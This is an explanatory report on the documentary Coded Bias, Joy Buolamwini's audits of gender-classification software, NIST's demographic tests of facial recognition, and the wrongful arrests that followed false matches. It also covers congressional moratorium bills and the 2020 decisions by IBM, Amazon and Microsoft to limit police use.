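# Shalini Kantayya's Coded Bias and the push to regulate facial recognition

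## What does Coded Bias argue, and how strong is the evidence behind it?

*Coded Bias* is an American documentary about bias in artificial intelligence, mainly in facial recognition software, which compares an image of a face with stored images. The software is used for verification, which confirms who someone is, as when a traveller's face is matched to a passport photo. It is also used for identification, which searches a gallery of faces for an unknown person, as when police compare a suspect's picture with mugshots. Shalini Kantayya directed and produced the film, which premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2020. Its central figure is Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab who in 2016 founded the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), an advocacy and research organisation.

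### How the film came about

Kantayya was new to the subject. She had made *Catching the Sun*, a documentary about solar power, and *A Drop of Life*, a science-fiction film about a world water crisis. Organisers in 40 African villages used *A Drop of Life* to campaign for water rights, according to *Shalini Kantayya*, a speaker biography from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In an August 2021 interview, she said that three years earlier she had not known what an algorithm was. Then she read *Weapons of Math Destruction*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's book on software that scores and sorts people, and came across a TED talk by Buolamwini.

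The talk supplied the film's opening. Buolamwini (2019) told the House science committee in written testimony that face-analysis software could not find her "dark-skinned face until I put on a white mask", an experience that led her to set up the AJL. Kantayya follows her through a series of tests on commercial products to a congressional hearing in 2019. Kantayya has said that she knew she had a film only when Buolamwini testified.

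Kantayya tells several other stories alongside this one. Silkie Carlo of the British campaign group Big Brother Watch observes police trials of live facial recognition, in which cameras check the faces of passers-by against a watchlist. Tenants in Brooklyn oppose their landlord's plan to put facial recognition on their doors. Other scenes cover automated decisions about job applicants and teachers. Kantayya also contrasts China, where the state uses the technology openly, with Europe, where data-protection law gives people some say, and the United States, where companies have met few rules. O'Neil appears in the film, as do Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji, Buolamwini's co-authors on the two studies that matter most here, so the people who produced much of the evidence also present it on screen.

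### Error and power

These scenes contain two separate arguments. The first is that face software makes more mistakes on some groups, above all women with dark skin, and that those groups bear the consequences. The second is that even a camera network that recognises everybody correctly gives a government or a landlord the power to track people who have done nothing wrong.

Better accuracy addresses only the argument about error. If a police force had a system that never misidentified anyone, officers would no longer stop innocent people who resembled suspects. They would also have a complete and correct list of who had attended each protest, which is a problem under the argument about power because the list is correct. Buolamwini said in a 2025 interview for PRINT's *Design Matters* that "accurate systems can be abused".

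Fixing the errors can even make the other problem worse. After Buolamwini's first audit, IBM wanted more varied faces to train on, so it assembled a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr under open licences. They had not agreed to help build facial recognition.

The remedies also differ. If the problem is error, it may be enough to impose a moratorium, which halts a use or sale for a fixed time or until a condition is met, such as the passage of a new law. If correct recognition is itself the threat, no test result will satisfy the critic, and the fitting remedy is a ban, which has no built-in end.

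Kantayya supports the argument about power with cases, which are probably the only evidence anyone could offer for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) reports that the Chinese government has used the technology widely to watch the Uyghur population, so the capability is real. Any claim about how far police in a country with independent courts would go with it is a political forecast that no laboratory can test. Researchers can, however, measure the film's claims about error.

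All 52 reviews of *Coded Bias* that Rotten Tomatoes collected were favourable, with an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, and the film received an Emmy nomination for science and technology documentary. Devika Girish in *The New York Times* picked out both arguments and admired how easily Kantayya moved between them, while Nick Allen at RogerEbert.com praised the pace. Metacritic, which measures how positive each review is, gave the film a more moderate 73 out of 100 based on seven critics. Ashley Sosa gave it two and a half stars out of five in *Video Librarian*, finding it engaging and humane but noting how little technical detail it contains. Viewers might count that for or against the film depending on what they already know, but the missing detail is important for judging its argument about error.

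### What Buolamwini and her colleagues tested

The white mask story concerns face detection, the step at which software finds a face in a picture. Buolamwini's best-known studies tested a different task, gender classification, in which software guesses from a face image whether the person is a man or a woman, without identifying them. Much of the later dispute is about the difference between these tasks, which publicity for the film tends to conflate. The synopsis for PBS's *Coded Bias*, for instance, describes a fight to expose discrimination "within facial recognition algorithms".

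*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is an algorithmic audit, an outside test of a system's performance, with results broken down by skin type and gender. Buolamwini and Gebru first labelled two existing collections of test pictures by skin type and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, so a product could score well on either and still fail on dark skin. They then built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women members, and the countries lie towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale that doctors use to classify skin. Buolamwini and Gebru called types I to III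 lighter and types IV to VI darker.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The table shows the percentage of faces whose gender each product got wrong.

| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
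| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A coin would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of a third on a two-way choice is very poor. Yet a customer who saw only the left-hand column would have thought IBM's product right about seven times in eight. The overall figure is an average of the four groups, each weighted by its share of the benchmark: 21.3% darker women, 25.0% darker men, 23.3% lighter women and 30.3% lighter men. For IBM the sum is

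(0.213 × 34.7) + (0.250 × 12.0) + (0.233 × 7.1) + (0.303 × 0.3) = 7.39 + 3.00 + 1.65 + 0.09 ≈ 12.1.

Darker-skinned women are about a fifth of the people in the benchmark but account for about three-fifths of the mistakes. The average error rate also depends heavily on who is in the test. In IJB-A, an older collection, darker-skinned women were 4.4% of the people and lighter-skinned men were 59.4%. If the benchmark had that mix and IBM's four error rates stayed the same, the average would fall to about 5%, and the product would look more than twice as good.

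Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether the photographs, rather than the software, could explain the errors, since the European portraits were generally sharper and more evenly posed than the African ones. They repeated the analysis with South Africa alone, whose parliament had consistent, high-resolution pictures and members of widely varying skin type. The pattern held, with Microsoft's product misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. They were more careful about the cause, suggesting that dark skin may go together with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. Skin colour itself would then be only part of the explanation.

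The study used formal portraits of cooperative people, and its labels allowed for only two genders, which the researchers assigned from names, titles and appearance. Despite these limits, it is strong evidence that the three products failed much more often on darker-skinned women.

The follow-up paper, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), tested whether publicity changed anything. Buolamwini and Gebru had sent the original paper to the three companies in December 2017 with their names removed, and named them publicly in February 2018. When Raji and Buolamwini reran the benchmark on 21 August 2018, all three companies had released new versions, IBM within 66 days and the other two in a little over six months. Error on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's gap between its best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5, and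 Face++ improved similarly. IBM still had a gap of 16.7 points, about half of what it had been.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon, which was then promoting its Rekognition product to police, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women and also no lighter-skinned men.

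This comparison between named and unnamed companies is not quite an experiment, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and both may have been improving too. But IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, so the audit probably prompted at least their repairs. Companies' own figures also need some care. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, where the auditors measured 16.97%, because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

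### Does the gap exist in identification?

Amazon rejected the comparison, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, has argued similarly. They argue that guessing a person's gender is a different task from identifying them, so errors in one reveal little about the other, and that the best identification systems show only small differences between groups.

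The point about the two tasks is right, and Buolamwini and Gebru had listed identification and verification as future work. The point shows only that identification needed separate testing, not that it is free of the problem.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made an early attempt at such a test. It used Amazon's Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members, and people of colour were over-represented among the false matches. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, although its documentation recommended 99% for police work, and that a gallery containing many people of colour would produce more false matches for people of colour. Both objections are reasonable, as is the ACLU's answer that a product with an unsafe default and little guidance is itself dangerous.

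Far better evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests facial recognition software on large government photo collections. Its December 2019 report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*, covered 189 algorithms. NIST distinguishes false negatives, where the software fails to match two pictures of the same person, from false positives, where it matches pictures of two different people. A false negative means trying again when someone is unlocking a phone, but a false positive in a police search can put an innocent person under suspicion.

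NIST reported that most of the algorithms performed differently across groups. In one-to-one matching, false positives were 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm, and African American women often had the highest rates. Buolamwini had found this kind of gap in gender classification, and NIST found it in facial recognition itself.

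The same study also contains the best support for the objection. In a passage reproduced by Explore AI Ethics (2019), NIST said it could detect no difference in false positives in some developers' highly accurate identification algorithms. According to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics*, NIST also advised caution in drawing conclusions from studies like Buolamwini's. So in 2019 the objection was true of only a few products, and a police department needed to know whether it had bought one of them.

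Accuracy has improved a great deal since. According to the Federation of American Scientists' account of NIST's results, the rate at which the best systems miss a match between two good frontal photographs fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025, and the error rate in searches of a large mugshot gallery fell by a factor of five. Whether the gaps between groups have closed depends on the type of error. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, from June 2026, credits the top-ranked algorithms with very low differentials. NIST's figures support this for false negatives, but not for false positives in one-to-one matching. In NIST's tables of March 2025, the ten best performers had an average false positive rate about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. With the best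 algorithm, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, or roughly one comparison in 50 against one in 15,000.

The largest of these ratios are somewhat suspect. Narrow groups contain few people, and dividing one noisy estimate by another makes the noise worse. Cameras and the number of visa photos filed under the wrong name also differ between countries. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading vendor, told the Federation's researchers that in practice his company sees a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. Although that figure comes from a vendor, it suggests that 23 may be too high for some products and settings.

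One-to-one results also don't automatically carry over to searches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that some search software compares the unknown face with every face in the gallery and sorts the results. With that software, the gaps do carry over, and they grow if the gallery contains many people from the affected group. For example, suppose the false match rate is one in a million comparisons for one group and 23 in a million for another. Searching a million faces from the suspect's own group would then turn up, on average, one innocent lookalike for a suspect from the first group and 23 for a suspect from the second. Other search software works differently, and NIST has to test it separately.

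All these figures come from fairly good photographs. When researchers used the system that did best on mugshots to match kiosk pictures against a gallery of visa photos, its miss rate rose from about one in 500 to one in 30. A still from a shop's security camera is usually much worse than a kiosk picture. No large collection of such stills exists with known identities and demographic labels, so nobody has measured the gap between groups well where it probably matters most. The Federation reports some evidence that the gap widens as the task gets harder. The objection is therefore strong for phones and passport gates but weak for the police searches that worry the film's campaigners.

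### Wrongful arrests

Known cases of harm are another check. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (June 2026) reported that US police are known to have wrongly arrested 15 people after a false match. That is probably a minimum. The ACLU had counted no cases in Kentucky, where a federal judge allowed a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio to go ahead in November, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

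Most of the people on the list are Black, though several are white, including Robert Dillon, the Florida man in the ACLU's suit. The disproportion could arise because false positives fall more heavily on Black people, because police search for Black suspects more often, or because mugshot galleries hold a disproportionate number of Black faces. Fifteen cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

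The individual cases are stronger evidence about police work than about software. Yu and Wessler, both of the ACLU, described 14 of them in April 2026. In at least seven, officers had put the software's candidate into a photo lineup. Because the software picks people who resemble the suspect, a witness who sees that face among random fillers will tend to choose it, and the lineup then looks like independent confirmation but isn't. Detectives in Detroit arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Nobody checked where she had been, although her social media posts would have placed her in Oklahoma at the time. A more accurate algorithm might have prevented the false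 match but would not have corrected that failure to check.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests with the help of facial recognition in their first five years of using it, so the known mistakes are few compared with how often police use it. But police do not always disclose that they used it. In Williams's case, they did not mention it in their application for the arrest warrant, and a defendant who never learns of the search has no reason to contest it.

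## What did Buolamwini ask of Congress, and what has Congress done?

On 22 May 2019 Buolamwini testified before the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, which investigates federal agencies. Its chairman, Elijah Cummings, a Democrat from Baltimore, opened the hearing by calling facial recognition "virtually unregulated". He said he wanted concrete recommendations that would preserve the technology's benefits and protect people from its abuse.

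### The hearing

The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's transcript, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), lists four other witnesses. Andrew Ferguson was a law professor who studied police surveillance, Clare Garvie researched police use of the technology at Georgetown University, and Neema Singh Guliani was a lawyer for the ACLU. Cedric Alexander had spent 40 years in policing and led the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives. Cummings deferred testimony from current law enforcement officials to a second hearing in June.

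Elijah Cummings, the committee's chairman, had a personal interest in the subject. In 2015 he had walked with protesters in Baltimore after Freddie Gray's death at the hands of the police, and he later learned that officers had used facial recognition to find and arrest people in the crowds. Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, had a similar worry. He recalled that the tax authorities had singled out people for their political beliefs, and he objected that the FBI could search driver's licence photos from about 18 states although no elected official had approved it. "It is time for a time out," he said. Mark Meadows, another Republican, told the committee that it had found the "sweet spot that brings progressives and conservatives together".

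The two parties agreed mainly on the argument about power. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, said he was worried that the software would work every time. Errors mattered more to the Democrats. The ACLU's test had falsely matched three of them with mugshots.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez asked Buolamwini whether facial recognition algorithms worked best on women, on people of colour or on people of different gender expressions, and Buolamwini said no each time. She said they worked best on white men, who were also their main designers. Ocasio-Cortez concluded that companies were trying to impose on the whole country a technology that was designed by one group and worked mostly for that group. The exchange made the research easy to follow but simplified it. Buolamwini's audits had measured gender classification, and one product, Face++, did marginally better on darker-skinned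 men than on lighter-skinned men. The audits had not examined who wrote the software.

### What Buolamwini asked for

In her opening statement, Buolamwini asked Congress, "at a minimum", to pass a moratorium on police use of facial recognition and to require all federal agencies, and all organisations using federal money, to disclose how they currently use face-based technology.

Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, set out her reasoning in five points:

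- Facial recognition was spreading with little or no formal oversight.
- Face surveillance put civil liberties at risk, above all for groups that were already vulnerable.
- Failures had serious consequences in policing, housing, employment and public services.
- The way developers collected and tested on people's faces raised further problems of privacy and fairness.
- Congress should therefore halt police adoption until it had suitable regulation in place.

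She was less clear about when the moratorium should end. In writing, she wanted it to last until lawmakers had adopted rules in partnership with communities. When Cummings asked her "Until what?", she said until there was enough scientific evidence that the technology was mature. Later in the hearing she gave both conditions together. The difference matters because software could pass every accuracy test while Congress still had no rules for its use.

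Beyond policing, she wanted companies to obtain opt-in consent before using face analysis in consumer products. She wanted NIST to publish the demographic make-up of its test collections, one of which she had found to be mostly male and lighter-skinned. She also wanted legal protection for researchers who audit commercial systems, since some of their methods might violate the federal law against computer hacking. Voluntary promises had already disappointed her, as many of the best-known vendors had declined to sign the Safe Face Pledge, a set of public commitments for companies that she had launched with Georgetown's privacy centre.

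Five weeks later, on 26 June, Buolamwini testified to the House Science Committee about AI more generally. She used the term "exclusion overhead" for the extra time and effort people spend fitting into a system designed around somebody else. One transgender Uber driver reported more than 100 requests to verify their account over 18 months. Drivers had to pull over and photograph themselves for each check, and Uber suspended this driver anyway because the photos were inconsistent.

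### The case for police use

Alexander was the only witness who resisted a moratorium. He thought the technology could help keep communities safe, and he called a citywide ban like the one San Francisco had just adopted an understandable overreaction. He thought the problem was how police acquired the software. A company sold it to a department that had no policy or training for it, and the public blamed the police chief when something went wrong. He wanted standards for both vendors and departments. By the end of the morning, he said a pause was worth considering if the harms were as serious as the other witnesses had described, but he still wanted to hear about the benefits first.

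A Democrat and a Republican each asked to enter into the record a submission from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which technology companies help to fund. ITIF's *Statement to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform Regarding Facial Recognition* (2019) argues that the software makes it practical for police to investigate small crimes such as parcel thefts, because officers otherwise have to search mugshots by hand or appeal to the public, which is slow and inaccurate. It adds that police in Fort Worth were using the software to search for missing children who might have become victims of sex trafficking. It also argues that the software should be compared with fallible human witnesses, since people are often poor at recognising faces of another race.

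The last point is a good one, though Guliani's partial answer was that a defence lawyer can ask a witness how far away they were standing or whether they had been drinking, but cannot cross-examine an algorithm. ITIF's evidence on public opinion is weaker. It cited a poll in which only 18% of Americans favoured strict limits on facial recognition if they came "at the expense of public safety", but the two sides disagreed about whether limits would make the public less safe.

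Neither Alexander nor ITIF said how many crimes police had solved with the software that they could not have solved otherwise. Buolamwini's reply was also flawed. Asked about legitimate police uses, she cited British trials with false positive rates above 90%, but that figure is the share of alerts that were false, not the share of people scanned who were wrongly flagged. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 passers-by, ten of whom are wanted. If the software catches all ten and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, about 91% of its alerts will be false. Those roughly 100 false alerts could still lead to an unacceptable number of wrongful stops.

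ITIF and the campaigners did agree on some remedies. ITIF wanted NIST to test cloud products such as Amazon's, and it wanted accuracy standards, including error rates by race and gender, for any system that police bought with federal grants. It also suggested that Congress consider requiring a warrant to track a person's movements.

### The tenants in Brooklyn

A moratorium on police use would not have helped the Brooklyn tenants in *Coded Bias*, whose dispute was with their landlord. Buolamwini told the Oversight Committee that in May 2019 lawyers had filed a formal objection for 134 tenants of two rent-stabilised buildings, where the owner planned to install a facial recognition entry system from a company called StoneLock. More than 90% of the residents were people of colour, most were women, and they included children and old people. According to the objection, the landlord had neither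 obtained their consent nor asked how well the product worked on such groups. StoneLock tried to reassure the tenants by saying that 40 of the hundred largest American companies used its technology. Buolamwini pointed out that office workers might look quite different from these tenants. She also argued that nobody should have to surrender face data for "a roof over their head".

That July three Democrats, Yvette Clarke of Brooklyn, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, introduced the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2019. It would have barred facial recognition from most federally assisted housing, but would not have applied to private landlords who took no federal money. Congress did not pass it, but the tenants won anyway when the landlord dropped the plan in November 2019.

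### The Moratorium Act

The bill closest to Buolamwini's main request is the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley introduced it in June 2020 with Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Pressley. It died in committee, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers Renew Effort to Ban Federal Agencies from Using Facial Recognition Tech* (2021). Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023.

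The *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* would bar federal agencies and officials from acquiring, possessing, accessing or using a "biometric surveillance system" in the United States. The term covers software that recognises people from their faces, voices or gait, live or in recordings, but not from fingerprints. It also covers software that logs facial characteristics to infer emotion. Agencies could not use results from somebody else's system either, so the FBI could not ask a state police force to run a search for it. NIST could continue testing products. The definition of facial recognition includes any automated process that "assists in identifying an individual", which is broad enough to cover passport checks at airports as well as searches for suspects.

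Anyone harmed by a violation could sue the federal government for damages, including punitive damages, or ask a court to stop the practice. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. The federal government could not use information obtained through a violation as evidence, and the officials responsible could lose their jobs.

Congress cannot simply order local police to stop using facial recognition, so the bill would withhold federal money. From the first fiscal year after enactment, a state or local government would lose its Byrne grants, a major source of federal funding for local law enforcement, unless it complied with a law or policy "substantially similar" to the federal prohibition. Garvie had told the committee in 2019 that police had bought most state and local systems with federal grants. But even a city that bought its software with its own money would lose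 its Byrne funding for everything else.

Despite its name, the moratorium has no expiry date, so it would amount to a ban if Congress did nothing. It would end only for particular uses that a later Act of Congress authorised. That Act would have to specify who could use the system and for what purposes, set rules for keeping and sharing data, protect free speech and due process, and set minimum accuracy standards, with accuracy rates "by gender, skin color, and age".

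The bill is in some ways stricter than what Buolamwini requested. She asked for a halt to police use, while the bill would stop every federal agency from using the technology. It would also require both of her conditions to be met before the moratorium ends, so accurate software would not be enough without legal safeguards. The bill mentions skin colour, where American law would normally say race, probably because of her research or work that followed it. Pressley, whose district includes AJL's base in Cambridge, had said at the 2019 hearing that federal agencies should not use the technology without authorisation from Congress, and the bill would make that authorisation a requirement.

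In other respects it falls short of her requests. It does not regulate private companies, so it does not address consent in consumer products. It also has no disclosure rule for organisations that spend federal money. Congress partly met that request with a 2022 law, the Advancing American AI Act, which requires federal agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI, with exceptions, but does not cover local police.

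### Narrower bills

Other members of Congress have tried to regulate the technology without stopping it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the Facial Recognition Act in 2022 and reintroduced it in 2023 and 2025. AGORA's *Facial Recognition Act* (2023) summarises the 2023 version, under which police would need a court order to use facial recognition and could not arrest anyone on a match alone. The bill would also require audits, public notice, and testing for accuracy and bias. Ferguson proposed similar rules at the hearing. He wanted to ban scanning of the general public but allow searches for a particular suspect if police could show a judge probable cause and had limited the intrusion on everyone else.

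The Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025 deals only with airport security. Its lead sponsors are Merkley and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. It would require the Transportation Security Administration to offer passengers a real choice about face scans and limit what the agency may do with the pictures. Neither this bill nor Lieu's appears to have reached a floor vote.

The latest of the narrower bills, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, would bar Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) from acquiring or using biometric identification systems and make them delete the data they have already collected. Individuals and state attorneys general could seek civil penalties. Markey, Merkley, Senator Ron Wyden and Jayapal introduced the bill on 5 February 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce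 Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026). It too appears to have stalled.

### What immigration officers do now

The sponsors were responding to ICE agents scanning the faces of people they meet, a practice that hardly existed when Buolamwini testified. Guliani complained in 2019 that the public knew little about how ICE used facial recognition. Agents now carry an app called Mobile Fortify, which lets them photograph someone and search several government databases for the face. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, describe agents using it throughout an operation in Minnesota early in 2026, for which the government deployed thousands of ICE and CBP officers. Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests, but that figure does not show how many depended on the app. People cannot refuse a scan, and ICE keeps the data for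 15 years, according to the endorsement of the February bill by EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation in Washington.

Both of the film's arguments apply here. Photographs taken in the street make mistakes more likely, and a correct match lets an officer identify a protester without asking who they are.

The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE and CBP, plans to extend the technology to local police. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that potentially more than a thousand agencies would receive an app that uses a person's face to check their immigration status. Some local forces already had access by June, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). The Moratorium Act would block this by forbidding the federal government to run the system and by withdrawing grants from places that used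 it.

### Why none of the broad bills has passed

Markey, Merkley, Jayapal, Pressley and Tlaib introduced the Moratorium Act again on 25 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Earlier versions made little progress. The Congress Docket's page *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* (2023) shows no action on the House version after the day it was introduced.

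In 2019 Cummings told the committee that he thought it could produce legislation, and that the open question was whether to impose an all-out moratorium while working out improvements. He died that October. *Recognizing the Threats* (2021), an article from the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, observed that both parties still seemed to agree that police use of facial recognition was a serious threat, but said it was unclear what Congress would do about it.

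Opponents had organised by September 2019, when a coalition of 39 technology companies, trade associations, police groups and researchers urged Congress to choose safeguards over a ban (ITIF, *Coalition Letter to Congress*, 2019). The signatories included NEC's American arm, according to Axios' *Tech trade groups oppose facial recognition ban* (2019). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) also objected to a moratorium. But more than 60 groups backed the ACLU's *Coalition letter calling for a Federal moratorium on face recognition*, so lobbying is only part of the explanation.

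Party politics explains more of the Moratorium Act's failure to pass. Its lead sponsors have been Democrats, joined by the independent Bernie Sanders. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so the Act needed Republican support even in 2021 and 2022, when Democrats controlled both chambers, and it did not pass. Jordan and Meadows had expressed alarm about facial recognition, but neither sponsored the bill.

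The Moratorium Act probably hasn't passed mainly because it is so broad. At the hearing, Republicans objected to secret monitoring by unelected officials. The act would stop that, but it would also end routine face checks at airports and take police grants away from most of the country. The airport bill would do far less and has a Republican among its lead sponsors. It hasn't passed either, so a narrow scope is evidently not enough.

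Delay has also made the task harder. Eleanor Holmes Norton, the District of Columbia's delegate, warned in 2019 that Congress would be regulating what police already did. Agencies have since built more of their work around the technology, and its makers want more government customers. Kimery (2026) reports in *Biometrics industry urges Congress to expand border screening* that an industry association asked Congress in October 2026 to expand biometric screening at land borders, with limits on profiling travellers.

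### Was it the "first-ever legislation"?

Publicity for *Coded Bias* says that Buolamwini was pushing for the "first-ever legislation" in the United States against bias in algorithms. It would not have been the first to regulate facial recognition. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to obtain consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans, and Guliani told the committee that people could enforce it in court. She also said that Vermont's attorney general had suspended the FBI's use of the state's licence photos because it broke state law. San Francisco had passed its ban eight days before the hearing.

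These laws concern consent and surveillance, so they don't settle whether the publicity is accurate about bias. But in April 2019, a month before Buolamwini testified, Wyden, Clarke and Senator Cory Booker introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made large companies check their automated decision systems for bias. Congress has passed neither that bill nor the moratorium.

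## Why did companies and cities restrict police use, and have the limits held?

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on facial recognition within four days in June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Amazon paused police use for a year, IBM dropped its general product for every customer, and Microsoft had no American police customers. The three companies are often said to have stopped selling the technology to police, but that is roughly right only for Amazon.

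### What each company promised

IBM acted first, on 8 June, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". Bernoff's *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints the whole letter, most of which concerns police misconduct, student grants and vocational schools. Krishna opposed using any vendor's facial recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling. He called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use the technology, but did not ask them to stop.

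Amazon followed on 10 June with a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced his company's position the next day in a live interview with *The Washington Post*. *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police* (Bekker, 2020) transcribes the interview at length.

| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
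|---|---|---|---|
| Product | General-purpose facial recognition and analysis software | Amazon's facial recognition (Rekognition) | Facial recognition technology |
| Customers affected | All | Police | US police departments |
| Duration | No end date | One year | Until Congress passes a law |
| Exceptions | None stated, but "general purpose" leaves room for custom systems | Organisations looking for trafficking victims and missing children | None stated, but no commitment on federal agencies |
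| What would end it | Nothing stated | The end of the year | A national law "grounded in human rights" |

Amazon and Microsoft announced moratoriums, and IBM withdrew a product. Only Amazon suspended existing business with police. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, for example, had been using Amazon's Rekognition to search its mugshots.

Microsoft's promise was narrower than it first sounded. Asked the following week about federal law enforcement, Smith said no such agency was using the technology but would not rule out future sales, according to FedScoop's *Microsoft president won't commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*. The ACLU had just released emails showing that Microsoft had tried to sell its product to the Drug Enforcement Administration between September 2017 and December 2018. The agency ran a pilot but had not bought the product by November 2018, because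 it was wary of the criticism the FBI had drawn for using similar software.

Smith also pointed to a law Washington State had passed that March as an example of the kind that would let Microsoft start selling to police again. It requires vendors to let outsiders test their products and requires police to get a warrant for investigative searches, except in emergencies. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the announcement a good step but wanted Microsoft to end police sales permanently.

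### Why June 2020?

The companies, especially Amazon, had been under pressure for two years. *Buolamwini Testimony in Support of S.1385 and H. 1538* (Buolamwini, 2019) cites protests by Amazon's employees and letters to the company from its shareholders, civil-rights groups and the Congressional Black Caucus. AI researchers had also publicly defended Buolamwini's audits after Amazon criticised them. Amazon still kept selling to police for almost a year and a half after the second audit. *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) records that its shareholders rejected several proposals about Rekognition and other surveillance products on 27 May 2020, two days after Floyd's death and two weeks before the moratorium.

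In an interview that September with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Kantayya called the announcements a "sea change" that she had never thought possible when she began filming. She credited the research of Buolamwini, Gebru, Raji and others like them, and the protesters who had connected the value of Black lives with the need for a moratorium, but she did not credit her film. She also repeated a version of the usual summary, saying that IBM and Microsoft would stop selling the software to police.

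Raji gave a similar account in *IBM, Microsoft, and Amazon Disavow Facial Recognition Technology*, a Radical AI podcast episode from June 2020. She attributed the announcements to years of advocacy followed by a moment of racial reckoning, but she was more sceptical about the companies. She said IBM had removed facial recognition from its public developer tools in September 2019 because it found the market unprofitable, and that announcing this during the protests was convenient for its image. If Raji's dates are right, IBM had already given up most of the business that Bernoff expected it to lose by taking its stand.

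The dates support Kantayya and Raji on the main point. The audits, campaigns and shareholder proposals were all in place by May 2020 and had not produced a pause, so the protests probably determined the timing. But protests against police violence don't by themselves lead a company to restrict facial recognition. Amazon could have donated to civil-rights groups and left its products alone. The earlier research and campaigning had made facial recognition an obvious product to give up.

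The credit is much harder to divide between the audits and the campaigns. Amazon said in its statement only that governments should regulate the technology and that Congress seemed ready to. It didn't mention the audits, the campaigns, Floyd or racial bias. Krishna named Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor in his letter and wanted bias tests that are "audited and reported", which is close to what Buolamwini had been asking for. Poor accuracy is unlikely to have been Microsoft's motive. Of the three companies, only Microsoft had submitted algorithms to NIST, which in 2018 ranked them first or second of about 150 on most measures, according to FedScoop.

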